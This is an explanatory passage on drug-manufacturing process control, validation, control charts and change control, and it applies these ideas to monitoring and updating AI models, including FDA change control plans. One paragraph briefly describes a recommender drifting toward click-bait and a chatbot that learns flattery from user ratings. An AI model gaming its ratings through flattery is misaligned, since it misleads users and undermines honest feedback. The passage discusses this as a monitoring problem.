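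Spectroscopy's *Process Analytical Technology (PAT) Model Lifecycle Management* (2023) describes both kinds of check on the Vertex line that makes Trikafta, a cystic fibrosis drug. If either statistic exceeds its limit, the system suppresses the NIR result and alerts the operator. In the example loop, the controller would then have to hold its last setting or rely on the feeder's scale, and the manufacturer would have to decide what to do with the powder already on the line.

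Continuous lines can divert suspect material to waste while production goes on. To time the diversion, engineers feed in a tracer and measure the residence time distribution, the range of times that particles take to pass through each part of the line. Suppose powder takes 40 to 80 seconds to get from the sensor to the diversion gate, and the sensor has no valid readings for 300 seconds. The first suspect powder reaches the gate 40 seconds after the gap in readings begins, and the last may arrive as late as 380 seconds after it begins. The gate must divert everything between those times, plus a margin for error.

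Short faults may not require diversion, because the blender smooths them out. In an example from the European Medicines Agency's text, a drug feeder can deliver 20% too much or too little for up to 90 seconds without moving the drug content outside 90–110% of the labelled amount. A simple formula for a well-stirred blender fits this figure. After *t* seconds of overfeeding by 20%, the blend is 20 × (1 − 2^(−*t*/90)) percent too strong. The excess is about 5% after 40 seconds, which is within the 10% limit, but reaches 18% after 300 seconds. Repeated 40-second spikes with 20-second gaps would take the content to about 14% above target, though each spike alone is harmless. The guideline suggests that manufacturers consider limiting how often such faults occur as well as how long each one lasts.

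A controller that acts every four minutes cannot correct a 40-second spike. The loop corrects slow errors, the blender evens out brief ones, and the diversion gate removes material when neither can correct the error in time.

### What validation of the loop has to prove

For a fixed recipe, the manufacturer shows that certain settings turned certain materials into good product, then has to argue that future materials will be similar. FDA's 2011 advice to concentrate on the measurement system and the control loop leads to a different argument. If the reading is close to the true drug content, and the control rule keeps the reading close to the target, then the drug content is close to the target. This argument doesn't depend on what disturbed the process, so it can cover causes that nobody listed beforehand. That is a major advantage because FDA expects processes to encounter variation their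 designers never saw.

This argument holds only if the disturbance doesn't affect the sensor's readings. Damp powder contains less drug per kilogram, and water also absorbs near-infrared light strongly, so moisture could both lower the drug content and distort the reading meant to detect the drop. Manufacturers therefore have to test the sensor on abnormal material, including material with the faults they expect the loop to correct.

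The loop also controls only the property it measures. A tablet with exactly the right amount of drug may still dissolve too slowly. In the European Medicines Agency's example of a fully continuous process, the manufacturer still tests coated tablets for dissolution, water content and microbes. FDA's 2011 guidance calls for special attention to operating limits and monitoring when a property is hard to measure, and gives microbial contamination as an example. A control loop would have been little help with Abbott's infusion bottles, because no sensor could have detected that one bottle in a hundred was contaminated.

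For the worked loop, the manufacturer has to keep the items on the left constant to keep its evidence valid:

| Fixed | Free to move |
|---|---|
| Target of 100% drug content | The drug content itself, briefly, within its specification |
| Equation, gain and four-minute interval | The size and direction of each correction |
| Feeder limits of 85 and 115 | The feeder's setting between those limits |
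| Calibration model and its limits for T² and Q | Raw materials whose spectra stay within those limits |
| Rules for diverting powder | The amount of powder diverted |

Refitting the calibration model changes an item in the left-hand column, so it needs its own assessment. As long as nothing in that column changes, every batch provides new evidence about the same system. FDA wrote in 2004 that data from a well-monitored process could support "validation with each manufacturing batch".

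### How much control the approved lines use

According to *Continuous Manufacturing of Small Molecule Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (Wahlich, 2021), focused attention on continuous manufacturing began only in 2014, ten years after the PAT guidance. The first approval came a year later. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, identifies the approved drug as Orkambi, Vertex's cystic fibrosis treatment.

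Medendorp and colleagues studied a tablet that contains 200 mg of one drug and 125 mg of another. They don't name it, but those amounts match a strength listed in Orkambi's *Summary of Product Characteristics*. The line dries granules in portions of about 815 grams, each roughly three minutes of production, and then mixes in a second powder that contains no drug. During development, some granules occasionally stayed behind in the dryer. If the line had added a fixed amount of the second powder, about 187 grams, to each portion, a portion that had lost a fifth of its granules would have made tablets with 4.5% too little drug.

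Vertex put a scale after the dryer and had a feeder add powder equal to 22.9% of the granules' measured weight. Engineers call this feedforward control because it measures an input and compensates before the product goes wrong. The line rejects a portion if the granules are more than 20% from their expected weight or the added powder is more than 13% from its target. A 13% error in the added powder would change the drug content by only about 2.5%.

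So this line adjusted itself by weight. Staff also tested one tablet from each portion with an NIR instrument. If the tablet failed, the portion was removed, but no setting changed. Vertex later replaced this test with the two weights and a calculation. Keeping the NIR models valid took a lot of work, since every new supplier or process change required another assessment and perhaps another approval. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and Canada each asked one round of questions and then accepted the replacement.

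Weights can't reveal damp or badly mixed powder, which NIR might have detected. Vertex had to show separately that the powder was well mixed, and it calculated that the drug content would stay within 5% of target even with extreme moisture in all but one of the cases it considered. A regulator may therefore accept a calculated outcome in place of a direct measurement if the manufacturer can support each assumption.

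*Spectroscopy* reports that on the Trikafta line, NIR triggers a warning when the blend leaves 95–105%, while feeder weights are used to decide whether to remove material outside 90–110%. The tablet line in the European Medicines Agency's text uses NIR to trigger diversion and feedback to control tablet weight. The worked loop goes further than these lines because it uses NIR to correct the feeder. It is closer to the agency's example of a chemical reaction, in which a sensor measures how much of one ingredient remains unreacted and the controller changes the flow of the other.

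RAPS reported that FDA has also held up Janssen's HIV drug Prezista as a success for continuous manufacturing, but a drug's success doesn't show how much of its production line adjusts itself. *Process analytical technology in continuous manufacturing of a commercial pharmaceutical product*, by Vargas, Nielsen and colleagues, describes an FDA-approved commercial site where an NIR model monitored the blends. Such monitoring can run without feedback to the feeders.

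More advanced controllers use model predictive control, in which software predicts the results of many possible sequences of settings from a model of the process. Among the sequences that stay within the limits, the software picks the one with the smallest predicted errors, applies its first step, and repeats the calculation when new readings arrive. ASTM (2020), a standards organization, distinguishes the process model, which makes the predictions, from the control model, which uses them to calculate what to do. A manufacturer would have to validate both, but the rule is still fixed and the sensor still checks the outcome.

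Reinforcement learning instead finds a rule through trial and error, usually in simulation, by rewarding actions that lead to good results. If engineers freeze the learned rule before using it, they can test it as part of a loop, though they can't read it as easily as an equation with one gain. They could also add a simple backup that takes over when the drug content is more than, say, 3 points from target. If learning continues on the production line, the second row of the table is no longer fixed, and earlier tests of the loop may not apply.

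Regulators have more experience with models than with learned controllers. RAPS's *FDA review finds growing use of process models to support drug submissions* reports that FDA officials counted at least 15 approved applications from eight companies between 2012 and 2025 that successfully used process models. Manufacturers can use such models just to trace material or predict quality, so the count doesn't show that any company lets a model choose its settings. The National Academies expect that future plants might need adaptive control, using models that combine known equations with relationships learned from data.

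### AI systems with a trustworthy measurement

The argument for the drug feeder depends on a trustworthy measurement of the outcome, available soon enough to act on, and a range of actions narrow enough to test. Some AI systems can meet these conditions, such as a neural network that sets the pump speeds in a data centre's cooling system, if separate thermometers check the temperature and simple software overrides the network near the limits. Engineers don't need to understand every choice the network makes as long as no allowed pump speed can do damage before the thermometers detect the problem.

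The vial factory could build a similar loop around its frozen inspection model. Every hour, staff could send 100 vials with known cracks past the camera, and software could lower the rejection threshold slightly if the model missed too many. The factory could test the whole permitted range of thresholds in advance. The loop would correct for a yellowing lamp cover that made all cracks fainter, but not for a new kind of crack missing from the test vials, just as the feeder's controller can't correct an error that its sensor doesn't detect.

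The continuously learning camera meets neither condition, because operators can be wrong and each correction can change millions of weights. Limiting the size of each change wouldn't help much, because engineers don't know which small changes are harmless. Input checks are also less reassuring for the camera's neural network, which may give very different outputs for nearly identical images. The calibration model is a weighted sum, so nearly identical spectra must give nearly identical estimates.

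A system that learns from clicks can count them perfectly, but a click is only a rough sign that the user got something worthwhile. The NIR sensor was also biased, but its bias stayed at 2 points whatever the controller did. A recommendation system's bias can grow as it learns, because maximizing clicks tends to lead it to items that attract many clicks relative to their real value. A chatbot that learns from user ratings can go wrong in the same way if flattering answers earn better ratings than accurate ones.

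Parts of such a product may still qualify. A company could freeze its chatbot and adjust only the share of answers that human reviewers check before users see them, raising that share when careful audits find more errors. If the share can move only between, say, 1% and 20%, the company can test both limits. Those tests would support the adjustment of the share, but the chatbot would still need separate testing.

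## Monitoring after approval: continued process verification

A control loop corrects only the property that its sensor measures, so everything else about a drug process can drift for years after approval. Manufacturers look for drift by plotting their results over time and checking which changes are too large to be due to chance. This is continued process verification, the third stage of FDA's 2011 scheme. Hospitals can monitor AI models with the same charts, but they often lack a prompt measurement of whether each result was good, which a drug factory has for every batch.

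### What manufacturers collect and who reviews it

After a factory finishes the qualification runs for a tablet, FDA recommends that the factory keep sampling at the qualification rate until it can estimate how much potency normally varies, both within a batch and from one batch to the next. The factory can then reduce the sampling to a level that those estimates support. It should recheck the variation from time to time and adjust the sampling accordingly.

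The factory collects data on incoming materials, half-finished material, finished tablets and the process itself. It also looks for signs of variation in complaints, failed tests, yields and reports of side effects. FDA recommends that a statistician, or someone with adequate statistical training, plan the data collection and analysis. Trained staff and the quality unit review the trends, and the quality unit should meet periodically with production staff to discuss them. FDA expects makers of older products to begin with this monitoring stage, since they already have years of production data.

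Manufacturers already had to conduct an annual product review. Under 21 CFR 211.180(e), they must evaluate each product's quality standards at least once a year to decide whether its specifications or procedures need to change. They must review a representative number of batches, including rejected ones, along with complaints, recalls, returned products and investigations. FDA cites the same section as the legal basis for stage 3, but it now asks for much more than an annual review. A reviewer in December might see only that every batch passed and miss a drop in potency that occurred in February.

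### A control chart for one tablet

Suppose the tablet's potency has averaged 100% with a standard deviation of 2 points. The factory plots one result per batch and draws control limits at 94% and 106%, three standard deviations from the average. These limits reflect how the process has behaved, while the product must stay within specification limits of 90% and 110%. A batch at 93% meets the specification but falls below the lower control limit, which is a sign that something may have changed.

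Quality engineers call the ordinary scatter inside the limits common-cause variation. A change with a particular source, such as a worn part or a different supplier, is special-cause variation. *Recommended Best Practices for Lyophilization Validation*, a guide to freeze-drying, makes the same distinction so that firms can find and remove special causes.

If the results follow a bell curve and nothing has changed, a batch falls outside the control limits with probability 0.0027, so the factory gets a false alarm about once every 370 batches. If average potency then drops by one standard deviation, to 98%, the lower control limit is only two standard deviations away. Each batch now has a 2.3% chance of setting off an alarm, and the first alarm comes after 44 batches on average. Release testing would take far longer to reveal the problem, because only about one batch in 32,000 would fall below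 90%.

The time needed to make 44 batches depends on the product. *Big data collection in pharmaceutical manufacturing and its use for product quality* (Žagar and Mihelič, 2022) describes a family of cholesterol-lowering tablets with 1,005 batches between November 2018 and April 2021. At that rate, 44 batches take about six weeks, but at ten batches a year they take more than four years.

### Measuring capability

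A stable process can still make bad product if its natural spread is too wide. Engineers compare the spread with the specification by calculating the capability index Cpk, which NIST's *What is Process Capability?*, from the US standards agency, defines as the smaller of two ratios:

(upper limit − average)/(3 × standard deviation) and (average − lower limit)/(3 × standard deviation)

For the tablet, both ratios are 10/6, so Cpk is 1.67. After the drop to 98%, the distance to the lower limit is 8 points and Cpk falls to 1.33. At a Cpk of 1, the nearer limit is three standard deviations from the average, and NIST treats any lower Cpk as poor.

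An estimate of process capability (Cpk) from a few batches is unreliable. By NIST's approximate formula, a measured Cpk of 1.33 from 25 batches has a 95% confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.73. With 100 batches, the interval narrows to between 1.13 and 1.53. NIST advises using at least 100 values for capability studies. The uncertainty in early estimates is a good reason not to reduce sampling right after qualification.

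Cpk also assumes a stable process, so a high value alone doesn't show that the process is under control. Nor does it show that the process is on target. *Drug Shelf Life and Release Limits Estimation Based on Manufacturing Process Capability* describes an insulin product with limits of 95% and 105% of the labelled concentration and Cpk values above 2. Its average was about 100.55%, so a Cpk of 2 required a standard deviation of no more than about 0.74 percentage points. But all six batches averaged above the labelled concentration, and the researchers couldn't explain why. If the process were centred on its target, six batches in a row would fall on the same side only about one time in 32.

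### Finding small shifts sooner

The three-sigma chart is slow to detect small shifts because each point reflects only one batch. A cumulative-sum chart combines evidence across batches. To detect a rise, the factory expresses each result as a number of standard deviations above the average, subtracts 0.5, and adds the answer to a running total. If the total goes below zero, the factory resets it to zero. If it exceeds 5, the factory investigates. The factory keeps a second total to detect falls in the same way.

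The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example with a normal average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The true average rises by about 1.3 standard deviations just before the eighth reading, when the running total is 0.14.

| Reading | Value | Standard deviations above 50 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
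| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The total passes 5 at the fifth reading after the change. A three-sigma chart would have limits at 35 and 65, and all 15 readings in the example fall within them.

The chapter also compares how many readings each chart needs on average to give an alarm:

| Shift in the average | Three-sigma chart | Cumulative-sum chart |
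|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 38 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10 |
| 2 standard deviations | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cumulative sum chart detects a one-sigma shift about four times sooner than a Shewhart chart and gives fewer false alarms. It is slightly slower to detect large shifts, so factories often run both charts. After a repair, a factory can start the totals at 2.5 instead of zero in case the repair didn't work. This shortens the average time to detect a one-sigma shift from 10.4 readings to 6.4 and makes false alarms only slightly more frequent.

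### The cost of overreacting

A factory could instead make a three-sigma chart detect shifts sooner by adding alarm rules, such as one for a long run of points on the same side of the average. The software firm SigmaXL calculates in *Shewhart ARL* that a chart with eight common rules finds a one-sigma shift after about 10 points. That is as fast as the cumulative sum, but the chart also gives a false alarm about every 88 points. Charting more properties also makes false alarms more frequent. A factory that uses ordinary three-sigma charts for 20 independent properties gets one about every 19 batches.

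False alarms waste time, and they do more harm if staff adjust the process in response. Suppose one batch of the tablet comes out at 103% by chance, and an operator lowers the next batch by 3 points. That batch now has its own random error plus an unneeded correction. An operator who does this after every batch raises the standard deviation from 2 points to 2.8 and cuts Cpk from 1.67 to 1.18. FDA therefore wants the calculations to follow written procedures that guard against overreacting to single events as well as against missing shifts.

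The false-alarm figures also assume that results are independent. Successive batches may share a delivery of powder, so one high result tends to follow another. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, describes a cumulative-sum chart designed to give a false alarm every 200 points. If half of each deviation carries over to the next point, the chart gives one every 38 points. The usual remedy is to predict each result from the previous ones and chart the prediction errors.

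### How the practice has fared

According to ISPE's 2024 review, stage 3 is the most advanced part of FDA's scheme in many organizations. The review collects the impressions of ISPE's own process validation team and gives no figures for uptake. Some firms do the minimum needed to comply, while others use the data to improve their processes. Most firms put off statistical analysis of differences between batches until stage 3.

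ISPE warns that firms can overwhelm themselves by charting every test result. They need to know from development which properties matter and how materials, settings and operators affect one another. Few people are experts in both the process and statistics. A manager who hears that a process is "not under control" may also think the product is bad when the process has only departed from its trend.

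Other evidence suggests that many manufacturers use fairly simple methods. Žagar and Mihelič write that drug makers normally use their production data only to confirm that materials and products meet predefined requirements. *Multivariate Monitoring Workflow for Formulation, Fill and Finish Processes* reports that most makers of biological drugs rely on specification checks or single-variable trend charts. Such charts can miss an unusual combination of individually normal values, the problem that T² and Q address for a sensor's spectra. The same article found few published monitoring plans for filling and finishing, although contamination at these late steps can reach patients directly.

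ISPE thinks inspection findings clearly show that FDA has adopted the new approach. By 2012 the agency had already cited firms for releasing product after revalidation failed to show that the process was robust. Regulators elsewhere seem slower to object to weak programmes, and ISPE suspects that some are still training their inspectors in statistics.

### Control charts for clinical AI

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) proposed that hospitals set up units to monitor their models with statistical process control, because patients, equipment and treatments change while a frozen model stays the same. It cites a model that predicted which emergency patients would need admission. The model relied partly on patients' breathing rate and how they had arrived, and its performance dropped when COVID-19 affected both.

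A hospital can chart the model's inputs, the outcomes it is meant to predict, or its errors. Input charts work before anyone knows the correct answers, and the European Union's draft Annex 22 provides for monitoring inputs. But a change in the inputs may be harmless, and the relation between inputs and outcomes can change while the inputs look normal. Error charts measure what the hospital cares about, but they don't show why performance fell. The hospital may be seeing more patients whose outcomes are hard to predict, or a new treatment may have changed the relation the model learned. To separate these causes, Feng and colleagues suggest methods that compare the original model with one refitted to recent data. A difference between the two indicates that the relation has changed.

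They illustrated the approach by simulating a model that forecasts a patient's blood pressure from their starting blood pressure and heart rate. One new patient arrived at each time point. At point 30, the team slightly changed the average starting pressure and made a larger change to the relation between the inputs and the outcome. A cumulative-sum chart gave an alarm at point 35. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one simulation with a fairly large change. Feng and colleagues acknowledged that very few studies had evaluated continuous monitoring on medical data, and most of those used simulations or a single private dataset.

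There is better evidence that models often get worse. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites research by Vela and colleagues, who studied 128 combinations of model and dataset from several fields and found that performance degraded over time in 91%. This figure doesn't measure how much harm resulted, and it isn't an estimate for medical AI in general. The article advises pathology departments to set warning and stop thresholds before using a model, and to look for the cause of a problem before retraining.

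In September 2025 FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in real use. It asked which measures to use, where to get the data, how to detect drift and what should trigger a response. The request created no new requirements. It suggests that FDA did not yet consider these questions settled.

### When correct answers are late or missing

A drug factory can test a batch within days, but a hospital that uses a model to predict 30-day survival must wait 30 days to check a prediction. If the model assesses ten patients a day, the hospital will get the first relevant outcome after a change only once the model has assessed 300 more patients. Feng and colleagues suggest also charting how well the model predicts an earlier outcome, such as five-day survival. The hospital would then get its first evidence after 50 patients, but this earlier check could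 miss a change that affected only later deaths.

The factory may never learn that a vial its camera accepted had a crack. It can still check the camera by having staff inspect a random sample of accepted vials, or by running known cracked vials past it. Suppose it runs 100 cracked vials a day and the camera normally misses an average of one. To detect a doubling of the miss rate, the factory can keep a running total, subtracting 1.44 from each day's misses before adding them. The 1.44 comes from Bourazas's formula for counts. While the camera works normally, the total tends to fall by 0.44 a day, but it is not allowed to drop below zero. After the miss rate doubles, the total rises by an average of 0.56 a day until it sets off an alarm.

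### When the model changes the outcome

Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients will soon have dangerously low blood pressure, and 80 of them would have it without treatment. Staff treat all 100 and prevent 60 of the episodes. Only 20 patients have low blood pressure, so 80 of the predictions look wrong in the hospital's records, though only 20 were. Feng and colleagues point out that a more effective model will seem to deteriorate faster. If the hospital retrained the model on these records without accounting for treatment, the model could learn to classify such patients as safe.

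Hospitals can get an unbiased estimate by withholding the predictions for a random group of patients and tracking their outcomes, but this may be unethical if the warnings help. They can instead use statistical methods that try to estimate what would have happened without treatment. These methods depend on strong assumptions that have to stay true for as long as the monitoring continues, and Feng and colleagues say there is no definitive solution.

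A hospital could also chart how often the model gives warnings and how often staff treat patients in response, much as engineers can watch the drug feeder's setting for faults that its control loop hides. A sudden rise in warnings or treatments would be a reason to investigate, though it wouldn't show whether the warnings were correct.

### When patients differ and averages hide failures

Control charts come from factories, which control their materials and collect fairly uniform data. Hospitals can't choose which patients arrive. Winter brings more respiratory illness, and a new clinic nearby can change the mix of patients within weeks. A simple chart may flag every winter as a fault. Feng and colleagues propose predicting the normal value from the season and other known influences, then charting the difference between the observed and predicted values. For images and written notes, software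 can first reduce each input to a short list of numbers, much as the near-infrared sensor reduces a spectrum to scores. The charts can then detect only changes that show up in those numbers.

An average can also hide a serious failure in a small group. Suppose a model assesses 1,000 patients a month and makes errors on 5% of them. Its error rate then rises to 15% for a group that makes up a tenth of the patients, perhaps because one clinic has bought a new scanner. The overall rate rises only to 6%, and a three-sigma chart of that rate would take about a year, on average, to trigger an alarm. A separate chart for the group would probably trigger one in the first month.

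*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends monitoring subgroups as well as overall performance. Drug makers have a similar reason to look within batches, since the average fill of a batch of vials can be correct even if one needle underfills all its vials. But a hospital will get many more false alarms with 20 subgroup charts than with one, and very small groups may provide too few patients for a useful chart. The hospital also has to choose the right groups. If it charts patients by age and sex, it may not notice that all the errors come from one scanner.

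### Who monitors, and against what

Drug makers monitor their own processes, but Feng and colleagues think an AI vendor has a conflict of interest in judging its own product. They would have an independent body do the monitoring and let regulators suspend a model that drifts at several sites. A hospital knows its own patients best, but a vendor can compare results from many hospitals and may notice a problem too rare to show up in one. Feng and colleagues expect hospitals and vendors to share the work.

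Updates also make control charts harder to use, because a chart's limits must be calculated from a stable period. A hospital that replaces its model every three months and charts one error rate a week gets only 13 readings per version, about half the 25 that NIST considers the minimum for even an approximate capability estimate. The hospital could use limits from earlier versions, but then an alarm might mean only that the new version behaves differently. It could also run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks to compare them on the same patients.

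A continuously learning model may never have a stable period. The hospital can still compare the model's error rate with a fixed limit, such as 5%, and stop using the model if the rate exceeds that limit. But to go back to a version that worked, the hospital must have saved earlier copies and know which of them was good. Methods for continuous updating don't remove the need to check errors. Feng and colleagues note that many of these methods guarantee only that the changing model will do better than the original on average over several years, and such a model could still do worse for a particular group of patients or for months at a time.

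## Approving future changes in advance

Control charts are used to detect unintended changes, but manufacturers also change their processes on purpose. They replace worn machines, switch suppliers and install new software, and each change puts some of the old validation evidence in doubt. A regulator can review these changes one by one, or approve a planned change in advance along with the tests that the result must pass. Drug makers already use advance approval for some routine changes, and FDA has extended it to AI in medical devices. It suits models that a developer retrains and tests before release, but if the tests are poorly chosen, a long series of approved updates can make a model much worse.

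### Change control and reporting tiers

Suppose the vial factory wants to buy rubber stoppers from a second supplier. Before using them, it has to go through change control, the procedure for assessing and approving any change, with retesting where necessary. Staff write down exactly what will change. Engineers and chemists work out which quality attributes the new stopper could affect. For instance, it might seal less tightly or release traces of a chemical into the drug. The quality unit approves a set of tests, reviews the results and decides whether the factory may use the stopper. An assessment like this might have caught the loss of antibacterial rubber from Abbott's cap liners in 1970.

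The manufacturer of an approved drug must also notify FDA if it changes any condition set out in the approval. Congress revised the law on such changes in 1997, and FDA implemented the revision in *Supplements and Other Changes to an Approved Application* (2004). The resulting regulation, 21 CFR 314.70 (eCFR, *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*), sorts changes into three tiers by how likely they are to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency.

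| Tier | What the manufacturer files | When it may sell the changed product | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | A supplement to the approval | After FDA approves it | A different sterilization method |
| Moderate | A supplement | 30 days after FDA receives it, or at once for some changes | A new container closure that doesn't affect quality |
| Minor | An entry in the next annual report | At once | A replacement machine of the same design |

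In every tier, the manufacturer has to assess the effects of the change before selling the product. If FDA replies during the 30 days that the change is major or that information is missing, the manufacturer has to wait. Loosening a specification is normally a major change, but a manufacturer can add a test that gives more assurance as soon as FDA receives the supplement.

### Agreeing on the test beforehand

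Under paragraph (e) of the same regulation, a manufacturer can ask FDA to approve a protocol for a type of change it expects to make later. This protocol, which FDA calls a comparability protocol, lists the tests and the results that would show no adverse effect on the drug. Following it reduces the risk of such an effect, so FDA may let the manufacturer report the change in a lower tier. A factory that expects to add a second filling line might commit to making three batches on it, measuring fill volumes and impurities, and storing samples for six months. If everything passes, it might file a 30-day supplement instead of waiting for approval.

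Manufacturers extend shelf lives in a similar way. A new drug might go on sale with a two-year shelf life while the manufacturer keeps testing stored batches under a protocol included in the drug's approval. If the batches still pass after three years, the manufacturer can extend the shelf life and mention this in its annual report.

When FDA approves a protocol, it gives up the chance to examine the results before patients receive the product. The acceptance criteria replace a reviewer's judgment, so the people who write them must anticipate whatever might go wrong. This is feasible for a filling line, because engineers know how such machines fail.

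ICH developed the idea further in its Q12 guideline. The manufacturer and the regulator agree on a list of "established conditions", the details of a product and its manufacture that are necessary to assure quality. The manufacturer must report changes to these conditions but can change other details under its own quality system. Under a Q12 change protocol, the regulator first approves the planned change and its tests. The manufacturer later makes the change, runs the tests and reports the results in the agreed reporting tier. If a test fails, the manufacturer can't use this easier route.

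### Recalibrating a near-infrared model

The closest drug-industry precedent for retraining an AI model is refitting the calibration model of a near-infrared sensor, which a control loop may rely on. When a supplier's powder becomes coarser, chemists may need to refit the model with added samples. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the use of near infrared spectroscopy by the pharmaceutical industry* (2014) recommends such updates as a means of continuous improvement.

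The agency makes changes manageable by having the manufacturer define a scope for the method. The scope covers what the method measures, in which material and over what range, as well as the equipment, the type of model and the statistical criteria it must meet. The manufacturer can make changes within the approved scope under ordinary GMP, but it must still revalidate the model and keep the evidence for inspectors. To go outside the scope, it must file a variation, the European equivalent of a supplement.

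The European Medicines Agency's *Addendum to EMA/CHMP/CVMP/QWP/17760/2009 Rev 3* (2024) works through a hypothetical method for measuring the drug in a tablet. The table gives some of its examples. A latent variable is one of the scores the model reduces a spectrum to.

| Part of the method | Within the scope | Outside the scope |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration samples | Add new ones, including outliers and tablets that failed their specification | Extend the range beyond 75–125% of the intended drug content |
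| Wavelengths | Narrow the range from 1030–1140 to 1030–1120 nanometres | Widen it to 1020–1170 |
| Latent variables | Keep four | Use five |
| Limits for rejecting unfamiliar spectra | Tighten | Loosen |
| Measurement | Fit a new lamp of the same type | Measure reflected light instead of light that passes through the tablet |

Most of the changes in the last column need only the lowest category of variation, which the manufacturer can report after making the change if it has shown equivalent performance. Switching to reflected light falls into a higher category, but the manufacturer can lower the category by getting a change protocol approved first.

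A tighter setting isn't always safer. In the European Medicines Agency's *Overview of comments received* on the addendum, a commenter objected that narrowing the wavelength range would directly affect the model's performance, and worried that readers would take the example as permission for any narrowing. The agency called the comments helpful but outside the scope of that revision. The objection seems right, since a model that uses fewer wavelengths has less information. The change is acceptable only because the manufacturer must then revalidate the model against unchanged criteria.

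The agency wants manufacturers to specify and limit these criteria "to avoid a drift into unsuitability" over the method's life. Suppose the approved limit on prediction error is 1.2 points and the first model's error is 0.9. Three updates might raise the error to 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. A fourth that raised it to 1.3 would fail, even though it was only 0.1 worse than the third, because the limit stays the same when the model is updated.

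For methods that identify a material, the agency asks the manufacturer to test the method after each change on at least two sets of samples that it is most likely to confuse. If the method can't tell them apart, the manufacturer must fully revalidate the model. The manufacturer must also check periodically that these are still the right samples.

Under FDA's *Development and Submission of Near Infrared Analytical Procedures* (2021), manufacturers rate each change by its possible effect on the method's performance and on the quality of the drug, rather than working within a single approved scope. If both effects could be high, the manufacturer needs prior approval, as when it replaces the sensor used to release finished tablets and has to build a new model. A new model built from a new set of samples needs a 30-day supplement if the factory uses it only on raw or half-finished material. Adding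 a few spectra to a model used to release finished tablets can go in the annual report if the new sample sets are equivalent to the old ones, the chemists process the data and choose the number of latent variables as before, and the model meets the same or stricter limits. Some smaller updates need no report, but the factory's quality unit must approve them.

The vial factory could write a similar scope for its inspection camera. It would fix the network's structure, the camera, the type of vial, the list of defects, the test and the pass mark, and leave the engineers free to add photographs and retrain. This would be a sensible way to manage a periodically updated model, but it would offer less protection than it does for a sensor. A calibration model with four latent variables remains a weighted sum after refitting, so an update can change it in only a few ways, whereas a retrained network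 can stay within the scope and still classify many individual vials differently. The chemists can also check any estimate against an established laboratory method, which the European guideline requires the manufacturer to keep in the authorized specification, while the camera's scope would depend almost entirely on the quality of its test vials.

### FDA's plans for medical AI

The FDA has historically approved medical AI only as frozen models. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) gives the example of ContaCT, which alerts a specialist when a brain scan suggests that a large blood vessel is blocked. In the study that supported its approval, ContaCT detected 87% of blockages (its sensitivity) and cleared 89% of the scans without one (its specificity). Its maker might want to retrain it on more scans, but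 under the ordinary rules each significant change would need another submission.

In April 2019 FDA published a discussion paper proposing that manufacturers describe their planned changes, and how they would control them, in the original application. Congress gave the idea a legal basis on 29 December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a manufacturer doesn't need a new submission for a change consistent with a predetermined change control plan that FDA has approved or cleared. FDA issued draft guidance for AI in 2023 and a final version in December 2024. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends the same three parts. FDA has also drafted a policy on such plans for medical devices in general.

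The first part describes the planned modifications. In the 2024 text, FDA recommends that the plan cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These may include retraining on new data of the same kind to improve accuracy, accepting images from another model of scanner, or adapting the device to a subgroup of its approved patients after collecting more data on them. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, so the maker of stroke software couldn't use the plan to turn it into a detector of brain tumours. The manufacturer should also state how often it will update the device, whether updates will install automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

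The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It has four components:

- Data management covers where new scans will come from, who will label them, and how the manufacturer will keep test scans away from the people and software that train the model.
- Retraining covers which parts of the model may change and what triggers an update, such as a set number of new scans or signs of drift.
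- Performance evaluation covers the measures, statistical tests and pass marks. The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original device and the last version.
- Update procedures cover installation, monitoring after release, and what the manufacturer will tell users.

If a modification fails its test and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the failure and not install the change. It may repeat the test if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. That exception is reasonable if, say, a corrupted disk caused the failure, but a manufacturer eager to release an update could abuse it.

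The third part, the impact assessment, sets out the benefits and risks of each modification, how the modifications might affect one another, and their cumulative effect. For example, retraining for a new scanner might be harmless by itself but reduce accuracy for a patient group that another modification was meant to help.

FDA reviews all this with the device. If the manufacturer later departs from the plan, the device generally becomes adulterated and misbranded, legal categories that also apply to badly made drugs. Changing the plan itself normally requires a new submission. These limits make a plan much narrower than a general permission to update.

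The European Union's AI Act has a comparable rule in Article 43(4). The provider of a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, must put it through a conformity assessment and then a new one after any substantial modification. For systems that keep learning in use, a change isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation at the first assessment. That documentation must also explain how the system will keep complying with the Act.

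FDA has to authorize an American plan, but for most of the uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outside body has to agree that the planned changes are narrow enough or the tests strict enough. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the Union has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other European safety laws already cover.

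### How approved updates can add up to a bad model

Suppose a model classifies 90% of scans correctly, and its plan allows each update to be up to two percentage points worse than the version it replaces. Some margin is necessary, because no test of reasonable size can prove that two versions are exactly equal, and an update may have other benefits, such as working with a new scanner. But ten updates in a row could each lose two points and pass their tests, leaving the model at 70%.

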